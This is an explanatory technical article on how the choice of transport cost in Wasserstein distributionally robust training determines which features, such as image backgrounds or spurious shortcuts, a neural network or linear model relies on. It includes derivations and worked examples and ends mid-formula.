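# Choosing the transport cost in Wasserstein robust training of neural networks

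## Wasserstein robust training and the transport cost

Wasserstein robust training trains a machine learning model, usually a neural network, to perform well on data that differ from its training data. Instead of minimising the average error on the training examples, as ordinary training does, it minimises the error on the worst data distribution within a set distance of those examples. It belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research and statistics that protects decisions against mistakes in an assumed probability distribution. The distance is computed from a transport cost, a rule that assigns a penalty to turning one example into another, so choosing the rule means choosing which changes in the data the model should withstand.

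### A classifier that looks at the background

A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs can get most training images right from the background alone, because most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of trees. The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM does nothing to discourage the network from relying on the background, because doing so lowers the average loss just as relying on the beak does.

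The shape of the bird is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. The background is a shortcut feature, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not after the data change. A semantic shift is a change of background, style or context that does not change the correct label. It usually alters many pixels.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this failure. They cut waterbirds and landbirds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.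 A standard image network trained with ERM had a test accuracy of 97.3% when they weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst combination, known as worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. The network had fitted all the training images perfectly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land.

Later results on Waterbirds are much better. Group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's average loss, reached 86.0% in the same paper with early stopping. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO and 86.7% for JTT, which needs group labels only for validation. Both methods need background labels for at least some images.

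The other dataset that recurs in this literature is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It uses the grey handwritten digits of MNIST. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and a quarter of the labels then flip at random, so a digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green. The data are split into three environments, which are subsets collected under different conditions. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM produced a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far worse than guessing. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% at test, close to the 75% ceiling for any predictor that ignores colour.

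*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. Colour is the better predictor of the label during training, so a network must use this shortcut to reach low training loss. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a network that recognised birds perfectly would not need the background.

### The distance, the ball and the training problem

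Write $c(z, z')$ for the transport cost, the price of turning example $z$ into example $z'$. The price is never negative, and leaving an example alone costs nothing. A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution over pairs whose first members follow $P$ and whose second members follow $Q$. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a plan for turning one pile of dirt into another: the coupling records how much dirt goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan,

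$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(Z,Z')\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$, and the pair $(Z,Z')$ follows $\pi$.

Suppose each example is a single number, the brightness of an image. In $P$, half the images have brightness 2 and half have 5. In $Q$, half have 5 and half have 6. One plan leaves the 5s alone and moves the 2s to 6. Another moves the 2s to 5 and the 5s to 6. If the cost is the absolute difference in brightness, both plans cost 2 (½×4 for the first, ½×3 + ½×1 for the second). If the cost is the squared difference, the first plan costs 8 (½×16) and the second costs 5 (½×9 + ½×1), so the distance is 5 and the optimal plan moves every image.

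Papers differ on whether to take a root of the average cost, so their radii are not always comparable. Kuhn and colleagues take the root, which would make the distance under the squared cost √5, or about 2.24. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, leave it out, so their radius is an average cost rather than a length.

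The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution $P_0$ contains every distribution that some plan can reach from $P_0$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$. In practice $P_0$ puts equal weight on each training example. With $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

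Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as a zero-sum game. The model-builder picks $\theta$, and an imaginary adversary then reshapes the data within the budget $\rho$ to make the loss as large as possible.

An example consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and the usual cost puts an infinite price on changing the label:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = c_x(x,x') + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}.$$

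The transport cost must prevent the adversary from changing labels, or it could relabel waterbirds as landbirds. But with labels fixed, the model must give the original label to whatever input the adversary produces. The transport cost should therefore also be high for changing the bird itself into a different bird.

### From distributions to single examples

A search over every distribution in a ball looks hopeless for a neural network. A duality theorem replaces it with a separate search for each training example. In the form that Sinha and colleagues use,

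$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\},$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

The robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ is the largest value of loss minus $\gamma$ times transport cost, over all changed versions $z$ of one training example $z_0$. When the penalty parameter $\gamma$ is large, few changes increase the loss by more than the penalty, so the surrogate stays near the ordinary loss. A larger $\gamma$ therefore means less robustness.

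Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short argument for why this works. They replace the limit on the adversary's total transport cost with a penalty proportional to that cost. Under the limit, changing one image leaves less room to change the others. With the penalty, the best change to each image doesn't depend on the others, so the joint search splits into one search per example.

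It remains to show that some penalty $\gamma$ gives the same worst-case loss as the constraint $\rho$ on transport cost. Any distribution in the ball has transport cost at most $\rho$, so its average loss is at most the average surrogate plus $\gamma\rho$, for any $\gamma \ge 0$. To show that some $\gamma$ makes this bound tight, consider two transport plans with costs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. Mixing them equally gives a plan whose cost and loss are the averages of theirs, so the worst-case loss is a concave function of the radius. A concave curve lies on or below its tangents, so the bound equals the worst-case loss when $\gamma$ is the slope of the tangent at $\rho$.

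The proof requires only a technical measurability condition on the loss and the cost. Earlier proofs required stronger conditions, and some required the cost to be a norm. The weaker condition leaves the modeller almost free to choose $c$.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) also describes the worst case for a finite training set. If a worst-case distribution exists, at least one such distribution moves each training example to a single new place, except that it may split one example between two places.

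For example, suppose there are two training examples, each a single number, and the cost is the squared distance. The loss rises with slope 1 as the adversary moves one example and with slope 3 as it moves the other. If the adversary faces a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of cost, its best move for an example with slope $a$ is $a/(2\gamma)$. With a budget of $\rho = 5$, the penalty that makes the average cost equal the budget is $\gamma = 1/2$. The examples then move by 1 and 3, at costs of 1 and 9. The average loss rises by 5, and 90% of the budget goes to the example with the steeper slope.

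Training methods, including the algorithm of Sinha and colleagues, often fix $\gamma$ in advance and never solve for the radius. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed $\gamma$ may be optimal for some radius but is not guaranteed to be close to optimal for the intended one.

### One shared budget or a budget for each example

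Pointwise adversarial training is the more common defence against small malicious changes to an image. It gives every example an allowance of its own:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;(x',y))\Big].$$

Here $d$ is a distance between inputs, and no example may move farther than $\varepsilon$. If moving one image by $\varepsilon/2$ is enough, the remaining $\varepsilon/2$ cannot be used to move another image farther.

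Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that this is a limiting case of Wasserstein robust training. It corresponds to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures a plan by its longest move instead of its average. At the same radius, an adversary with a shared budget is always at least as strong as one with a fixed allowance for each example. In the calculation with slopes 1 and 3, the shared budget raises the average loss by 5, while a fixed allowance of √5 for each example (the same radius, once the root is taken) raises it by about 4.47.

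The gap can be large in real networks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist pointwise attacks, on CIFAR-10 images. When no pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its range, the networks kept an average accuracy of 57.66%. When the images shared a budget of the same nominal size, accuracy fell to 45.46%. The shared-budget attack leaves misclassified images unchanged, makes small changes to those near the decision boundary and uses the remaining budget on images farther away. Accuracy dropped this way only when the attack used a loss designed to ignore images the network already misclassified. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the shared-budget attack left accuracy at 61.32%, so a poor search for the worst case can make a network look more robust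 than it is.

Training against a theoretically stronger adversary does not always produce a better defence. In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST tests, iterated pointwise training gave the lowest error against pointwise attacks, ahead of their own shared-budget methods. They suggested that their search may not have found the true worst case, or that the shared-budget model has a higher pointwise loss in exchange for protection against the stronger adversary.

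### What the ball contains

Image analysis uses the Wasserstein distance differently, to compare two images. It treats each image as a distribution of pixel intensity, and the distance measures the work of rearranging one into the other. Gao and Kleywegt give an example of this kind that ignores where the pixels are and compares only histograms of grey levels. In their example, a low-contrast copy of a picture lies at distance 30.7 from the true picture and 84.0 from one too dark to make out. In a Wasserstein ball around a dataset, by contrast, each distribution is over whole images, and moving mass means replacing one image with another. The distance between two images' pixel intensities is one possible choice for the cost $c$ inside such a ball.

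The training distribution puts weight only on images in the training set, so a ball around it based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative to the Wasserstein distance, contains only distributions that reweight those images. On Waterbirds, these distributions can give more weight to the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but they cannot include new ones. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, chose the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason, since a handful of images may represent a minority group badly.

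A Wasserstein ball contains distributions that put some weight on any input with a finite transport cost, which can include images that nobody ever took. The radius and the transport cost together limit how much weight the adversary can put there. Suppose the radius is 1. If moving a waterbird from a lake to a forest has a cost of 100, the adversary can do this to 1% of the images, and a model that relies on the background loses little. If the cost is 2, the adversary can do it to half of them, and the same model has a high worst-case loss. With a cost of 100, raising the radius to 50 would also let the adversary change half the backgrounds, but it would allow every other change with that cost too, possibly including changes that erase the bird. Only the choice of transport cost can make the background easier to change than the bird, because the radius just limits the total.

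### Four families of cost

A pixel-space cost uses a norm of the difference between raw inputs. Sinha and colleagues typically square the norm, while Bai and colleagues use the largest change in any one pixel value. The ordinary Euclidean version is isotropic, so it assigns the same cost to equal-sized changes in every direction. It does not distinguish bird from background, and replacing the background has a high cost because it changes so many pixels.

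Latent-space costs compare a network's internal representations of two inputs, which are the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Jo and colleagues use the output of the second-to-last layer. Two images with very different pixels can be close together in this space. How close depends on what the network has learned, and a network that has learned the shortcut may well represent the background too.

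Other costs depend on the label or on the model's loss. The simplest sets the cost of changing a label to infinity, and it combines easily with a distance in pixel space or in a latent space, as in the method of Jo and colleagues.

Knowledge-based costs bring in information from outside the training inputs. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, stress that a transport cost need not be a true distance, and study costs of the form

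$$c(x,x') = (x-x')^{\top}A(x)\,(x-x'),$$

where the matrix $A(x)$ sets the price of each direction of movement starting from $x$. This is a weighted cost: some directions are dearer than others. Their example is an investment portfolio. Returns that the options market expects to fluctuate more are cheaper to move, so the adversary explores those more freely. Sinha and colleagues mention a blunter version for images, with an infinite price on any change outside a chosen region. For the bird classifier, a cost of this kind would make the background cheap to change and the bird expensive, provided somebody already knows which is which.

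## How the cost decides which features the model may rely on

Assigning a low transport cost to changes in the background discourages a model from using it. For a small radius, robust training with such a cost works almost exactly like adding a regulariser to ordinary training, that is, an extra term in the objective that penalises some models more than others. The transport cost determines the form of that term, and for linear regression an exact formula gives it at any radius.

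### From a small ball to a gradient penalty

Suppose that moving an input by $\Delta$ costs $\|\Delta\|^2$ for some norm, and that labels cannot change. If the move is small, the loss on that example rises by about $g\cdot\Delta$, where $g=\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. (Training normally uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. This one measures how quickly the loss changes when the data change.)

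If the adversary moves an example by a distance $t$, its best choice is the direction in which the loss rises fastest per unit of distance. The loss then rises by $t\,\|g\|_*$, where

$$\|g\|_* = \sup_{\|\Delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\Delta$$

is the dual norm of $g$. The adversary must also divide its budget between examples, since the average of $t^2$ can be at most $\rho$. The total rise is largest when each example moves a distance proportional to its own gradient norm, which gives

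$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\rho}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For two examples with slopes 1 and 3 and a budget of 5, the second term is $\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt{(1+9)/2}=5$. This value is exact because the loss here is linear.

For curved losses, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) bounded the error from above and below in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the error is at most proportional to $\rho$. The penalty is proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, so the error is much smaller than the penalty when the radius is small. Their theorem also covers pointwise adversarial training, where every example has its own allowance $\varepsilon$ and the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient norm, instead of $\sqrt\rho$ times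 its root mean square.

The dual norm is where the choice of cost matters:

- The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so a Euclidean cost penalises the ordinary length of the gradient.
- If the cost depends only on the largest change in any one pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The adversary can change every pixel for the price of changing one.
- For the weighted cost $\Delta^\top A\,\Delta$, the dual norm is $\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1}g}$. When $A$ is diagonal with entries $a_j$, this is $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2/a_j}$.

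The penalty therefore uses the reciprocals of the weights in the transport cost. Halving the transport cost along a feature doubles the penalty's weight on the model's squared sensitivity to that feature.

A ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no term like this. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* that the ball's first-order term is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. That term depends on how unevenly the model performs across the existing examples, not on what would happen if the inputs changed.

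### The exact result for linear regression

A linear model predicts $\theta^\top x$, and its error on an example is $e=y-\theta^\top x$. With squared loss, the cost $(x-x')^\top A\,(x-x')$ and fixed labels,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-\theta^\top X)^2\big] = \Big(\mathrm{RMSE}(\theta)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta}\Big)^2,$$

where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the training data. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved this kind of formula for costs based on standard norms. The weighted version comes from Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

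The original proof uses the duality theorem, but there is a shorter way to see why the formula holds. Moving an input by $\Delta$ changes the prediction by $\theta^\top\Delta$. By the definition of the dual norm, a move that costs $t^2$ can change the prediction by at most $t\sqrt{\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta}$. The adversary pushes each prediction away from its label, so the absolute error grows from $|e|$ to at most $|e|+t\sqrt{\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta}$. The root mean square of a sum is never more than the sum of the root mean squares, so the worst RMSE is at most the expression inside the large brackets. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each example a distance proportional to its existing error, in the direction $A^{-1}\theta$ or its opposite, whichever makes the error larger.

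With a diagonal $A$, the quantity under the second root is $\sum_j\theta_j^2/a_j$. As $a_j$ falls towards zero, $\theta_j^2/a_j$ grows without limit unless $\theta_j=0$. A feature that the adversary can move at no transport cost must therefore have a zero coefficient, because otherwise the adversary could make the squared error arbitrarily large by moving the feature far enough. As $a_j$ goes to infinity, the term disappears and the model can use feature $j$ without penalty.

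The transport cost matters most when two features are indistinguishable in the training data. Suppose a shortcut $V$ equals the core feature $S$ in every training example. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, so every way of dividing that sum gives the same training error. The penalty alone determines the division, and $V$'s share is $a_V/(a_S+a_V)$. With equal costs, each feature gets half. If the cost of moving along $V$ is a hundredth of the cost of moving along $S$, $V$ gets about 1%. The theorem of Bartl and colleagues extends this beyond linear models by showing that, when several models tie for the lowest training loss, training with a small radius favours the one with the smallest gradient penalty.

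A Euclidean cost gives a method close to ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients smoothly. A cost based on the largest change in any one feature gives the square-root LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and can set some of them to exactly zero. Logistic regression also has an exact formula if the cost is the norm itself rather than its square. The robust loss is then the ordinary loss plus $\rho\sqrt{\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta}$.

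For a fixed penalty parameter $\gamma$, the robust surrogate for one example in linear regression is $e^2\gamma/(\gamma-\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta)$, which becomes infinite once $\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta$ reaches $\gamma$. A fixed $\gamma$ therefore limits how heavily the model can use features with a low transport cost.

The formula also shows why it makes sense to hold the labels fixed. In *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) let the adversary change a label at a transport cost of $a$ times the squared change. With a Euclidean cost on the inputs, the penalty becomes $\sqrt{\rho}\sqrt{\theta^\top\theta+1/a}$. When $a$ is small, $1/a$ dominates and the coefficients hardly affect the penalty. The adversary then uses most of its budget to change labels, and no choice of features protects against that.

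### A core feature and a shortcut

In a simple example, the label $Y$ has mean zero and variance 1, and two features each equal $Y$ plus independent noise. The noise has variance 1 in the core feature $S$ and 0.25 in the shortcut $V$, so the shortcut is the better predictor during training, as in Colored MNIST.

ERM gives the core feature $S$ a coefficient of 1/6 and the shortcut $V$ a coefficient of 2/3, with an RMSE of 0.408. The best model that uses only $S$ has coefficients (1/2, 0) and an RMSE of 0.707. If the shortcut reverses at test time, so that $V=-Y+{}$noise, the mean squared error of the ERM model rises from 0.17 to about 2.39, while that of the core-only model stays at 0.5. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 1 in both settings.

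Does robust training prefer the core-only model? With $A=I$, which charges equally for both features, the worst-case RMSE of the two models is

$$\text{ERM: } 0.408+0.687\sqrt{\rho},\qquad \text{core-only: } 0.707+0.5\sqrt{\rho}.$$

The core-only model has a smaller penalty than ERM but a much worse score at radius zero, so it scores better than ERM only beyond about $\sqrt\rho=1.6$, where both score about 1.51. A model that always predicts zero scores 1 at any radius, because changing its inputs doesn't change its predictions. Under an isotropic cost, then, at any radius where the core-only model beats ERM, using neither feature beats both models.

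If the weight on $V$ is cut to 0.01 and the weight on $S$ stays at 1, a much smaller radius, $\sqrt\rho=0.1$, is enough to change the ranking. ERM scores about 1.08, since its penalty includes $(2/3)^2/0.01$, and the core-only model scores 0.76. At this radius, the adversary can move $V$ by a typical distance of 1, or $S$ by 0.1.

Robust training optimises over all coefficients, so comparing two fixed models doesn't show which ones it would produce. The table gives the coefficients that minimise the worst-case error under each cost.

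| Weight on $V$ | $\sqrt\rho$ | Coefficient of $S$ | Coefficient of $V$ | Error in training | Error after $V$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (ERM) | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.17 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.622 | 0.17 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.461 | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.193 | 0.264 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.41 or more | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.453 | 0.047 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
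| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.426 | 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

*Errors are mean squared errors. The weight on $S$ is 1 throughout.*

Reversing the shortcut means moving $V$ by $2Y$. When the weight on $V$ is 1, this has an average transport cost of 4, so an isotropic ball contains the reversal only if $\sqrt\rho$ is at least 2. With a radius that large, the best model no longer uses either feature. When the weight is 0.01, the average cost is 0.04, so a ball with $\sqrt\rho=0.2$ contains the reversal, and the model trained on that ball still makes good use of the core feature.

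### Where an isotropic penalty leads

Setting the derivative of the robust loss to zero gives an equation for the best coefficients, as long as they are not all zero and the training error is positive:

$$\big(\Sigma+\lambda A^{-1}\big)\,\theta=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{RMSE}(\theta)}{\sqrt{\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and $\lambda$ grows with the radius. With $A=I$, this is the equation for ridge regression. In the two-feature example it gives

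$$\frac{\theta_V}{\theta_S}=\frac{1+\lambda}{0.25+\lambda}.$$

The ratio starts at 4, because the noise in $S$ has four times the variance of the noise in $V$. It falls towards 1 as the penalty $\lambda$ grows, but never goes below 1. When $\lambda$ is large, $\Sigma$ has little effect and the coefficients are close to $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\lambda$. Both features have a covariance of 1 with the label, so their coefficients become nearly equal as they shrink towards zero.

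An isotropic penalty does make the model rely less on the shortcut, and at first it also makes the model rely more on the core feature. The coefficient of $S$ rises from 0.167 to a peak of about 0.22 near $\sqrt\rho=0.6$. This happens because ridge-type penalties shrink the largest coefficient most, here that of $V$, and $S$ partly replaces $V$ in the prediction. Bartl and colleagues derived a general formula for the initial change in the coefficients, which here gives about $+0.18\sqrt\rho$ for $S$ and $-0.46\sqrt\rho$ for $V$.

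But the improvement never goes far enough to help after the reversal. The mean squared error is then

$$(1-\theta_S+\theta_V)^2+\theta_S^2+0.25\,\theta_V^2,$$

which is more than 1 whenever $\theta_V$ is larger than $\theta_S$ and both are positive. Under the isotropic cost this is true at every radius below $\sqrt\rho=\sqrt2$, where both coefficients reach zero. At no radius does the isotropic cost produce a model that beats predicting zero on the reversed data.

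A cost based on the largest change in either feature does even less to shift the model away from the shortcut. Its penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which in this example shrinks both ERM coefficients by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 4 until both reach zero together. The square-root LASSO, which uses this penalty, can drop features, but here it does not drop the shortcut before the other feature.

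With a general weighted cost, the limiting direction is $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$. If $V$ has a weight of 0.01, the ratio can therefore fall from 4 towards 0.01. In this example, the ratio can fall below 1 only if the modeller gives $V$ a lower transport cost than $S$.

The same limit affects features that have no influence on the label. Blanchet and colleagues, in their tutorial on robust estimators, simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 examples with two features. In one setting, only the first feature affected the label, and the correlation between the features was 0.95. The robust estimates varied much less between datasets than ordinary least squares estimates, but were biased towards zero. In that setting, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ is (1, 0.95), so a strong Euclidean penalty would give the irrelevant feature almost as large a coefficient as the relevant one. This does little harm while the correlation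 lasts, but the correlation behind a shortcut may not last.

### Why an isotropic cost is never neutral

The effect of choosing $A=I$, which gives a Euclidean cost, depends on the units of the data, so the choice is not neutral. It is still a reasonable starting point. SkWDRO's *Recipe for a good ground-cost for Wasserstein-DRO*, a guide to a software library for this kind of training, recommends a Euclidean cost for simple problems with no prescribed structure. The library also accepts other norms, a finite cost for changing labels, and costs that users write themselves.

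Suppose $V$ is a length in millimetres and somebody converts it to centimetres. Every value of $V$ becomes a tenth as large, so the same physical change has a hundredth of the squared distance. An isotropic cost on the converted data is therefore the same as a cost with a weight of 0.01 on the original $V$. ERM makes the same predictions in either unit because the coefficient becomes ten times as large. Robust training does not, and in the two-feature example the change of units alone determines whether the model fails after the reversal or mostly still works.

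Standardising the features doesn't avoid the problem. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is equivalent to using weights of 0.5 on $S$ and 0.8 on $V$, because their variances are 2 and 1.25. The limiting ratio of $V$ to $S$, in the original units, is then 1.6 instead of 1. The core feature $S$ is noisier and so has the larger variance. Standardising therefore lowers the transport cost of moving $S$ relative to $V$, which makes the model rely more on the shortcut.

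Another common step is whitening, which also removes the correlation between the features and corresponds to $A=\Sigma^{-1}$. The penalty then shrinks the ERM solution by a single factor, so the ratio stays at 4 at every radius until the coefficients vanish. None of these choices uses information about which feature is the shortcut, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Some methods try to infer it from the labels or the model's loss, and others use recorded attributes or data from several environments.

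### What carries over to deep networks

*On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) proves that the small-radius expansion, with its gradient penalty, also holds for residual networks, a standard deep architecture, idealised as having infinitely many layers. The error is at most a constant times $\rho$, with the same constant for all parameter values, so minimising the penalised loss comes within order $\rho$ of the lowest possible robust loss. The proof requires the loss to have bounded second derivatives in the input, so it does not cover networks built from ReLU units, which have a kink at zero.

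The exact formula does not carry over to deep networks, and even for linear models it holds only for certain losses. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that when the cost is a norm raised to a power above 1, the robust loss of a linear model equals the ordinary loss plus a fixed multiple of the dual norm of its coefficients only if the loss is a straight line or an absolute value. They considered convex losses and required the formula to hold for every data distribution and radius. The formula for squared loss follows a different pattern, which also fits a few other losses, such as the squared hinge loss used in some support vector machines. They proved, under similar conditions, that no other losses fit this second pattern. A deep network also has no single vector of coefficients to penalise, because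 the effect of changing an input depends on the input.

What the gradient penalty leaves out is easiest to see in linear regression. Writing $N$ for $\sqrt{\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta}$ and expanding the square gives

$$(\mathrm{RMSE}+\sqrt\rho\,N)^2=\mathrm{MSE}+2\sqrt\rho\;\mathrm{RMSE}\;N+\rho N^2.$$

The middle term, the gradient penalty, is zero for any model that fits the training data perfectly, whichever features the model uses, so only the last term still discourages the shortcut. Networks trained with the cross-entropy loss have a similar problem. Once a network classifies a training image correctly and with high confidence, the gradient of the loss at that image is usually close to zero, even if the network relied on the background. The ERM network on Waterbirds had fitted all of its training images.

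The last term also matters more when a feature has a low weight in the transport cost. At $\sqrt\rho=0.1$ with equal weights, the ERM model in the two-feature example has a worst-case mean squared error of 0.227, and the gradient penalty alone predicts 0.223. With the weight on $V$ cut to 0.01, the adversary can move $V$ ten times as far on the same budget, and the true value is 1.16 while the prediction is 0.71. A local approximation therefore works badly for costs that let the adversary replace a shortcut completely.

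*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives an exact second-order expansion that supplies the missing term for a wider class of problems. For an ordinary average loss, this term is half the curvature of the loss along the adversary's first-order move, and the same calculation for linear regression gives $\rho N^2$. But the theorem assumes that the data distribution puts no weight on any single point, which rules out a finite training set. It also assumes that the gradient stays away from zero, which rules out points where the model already fits perfectly.

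Bartl and colleagues proposed the size of the input gradient as a measure of a network's robustness that doesn't depend on its architecture or on any particular attack. This measure is sensible for small changes to an image. But replacing a lake with a forest is a large change in pixel space, and a network that is insensitive to small changes around every training image can still give a different answer when the whole background changes.

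## How large a change a pixel-space ball covers

Training neural networks with a pixel-space cost uses radii far smaller than the distance between two pictures with different backgrounds. This is partly because the training algorithm's guarantee holds only for small radii, and partly because a larger ball contains images whose labels are wrong.

### The training algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues minimises the average robust surrogate for a fixed penalty parameter $\gamma$. Each update has three steps:

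1. Draw a training example $z_0$ at random.
2. Starting from $z_0$, climb the gradient of $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ with respect to the input. The experiments used 15 climbing steps. Call the result $\hat z$.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the loss at $\hat z$ instead of the loss at $z_0$.

The third step can ignore how $\hat z$ depends on the weights $\theta$. At the maximum, a small change in $z$ has no first-order effect on the objective, and the cost term does not contain $\theta$. The gradient of the surrogate is therefore the gradient of the loss at $\hat z$. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, similar to other kinds of adversarial training.

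All of this depends on gradient ascent reaching the highest point. The loss of a neural network, as a function of the image, can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the image changes, so the loss never curves upwards by more than $L$. If the cost has a curvature of at least 1 in every direction, subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost adds a downward curvature of at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the difference is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. The weights then approach a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems.

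The squared Euclidean cost has a curvature of 2, so $\gamma>L/2$ is enough. In linear regression this condition becomes $\gamma>\theta^\top\theta$, which is exactly the range where the surrogate is finite.

The condition also limits how far an image can move. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so under the squared Euclidean cost the distance moved is the length of the loss gradient at $\hat z$ divided by $2\gamma$. If the gradient has length $g_0$ at the original image, the distance is at most $g_0/(2\gamma-L)$, or $g_0/L$ when $\gamma=L$. If the network classifies an image with high confidence and the loss there is nearly flat, the image hardly moves. This is why Sinha and colleagues promise only "small to moderate" robustness. For smaller $\gamma$ the algorithm still runs, but they describe it as a heuristic like any other.

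The guarantee does not cover ReLU networks at any $\gamma$, because the kinks in ReLU units mean that no finite $L$ exists. Finding the worst change for such a network is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues instead used ELU units, which are smooth.

### The certificate and the experiments

The same calculation gives a certificate, an upper bound on the loss under any shift within a given radius. Let $Q$ be the distribution that produced the $n$ training examples, and $P_0$ the training set itself. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

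$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

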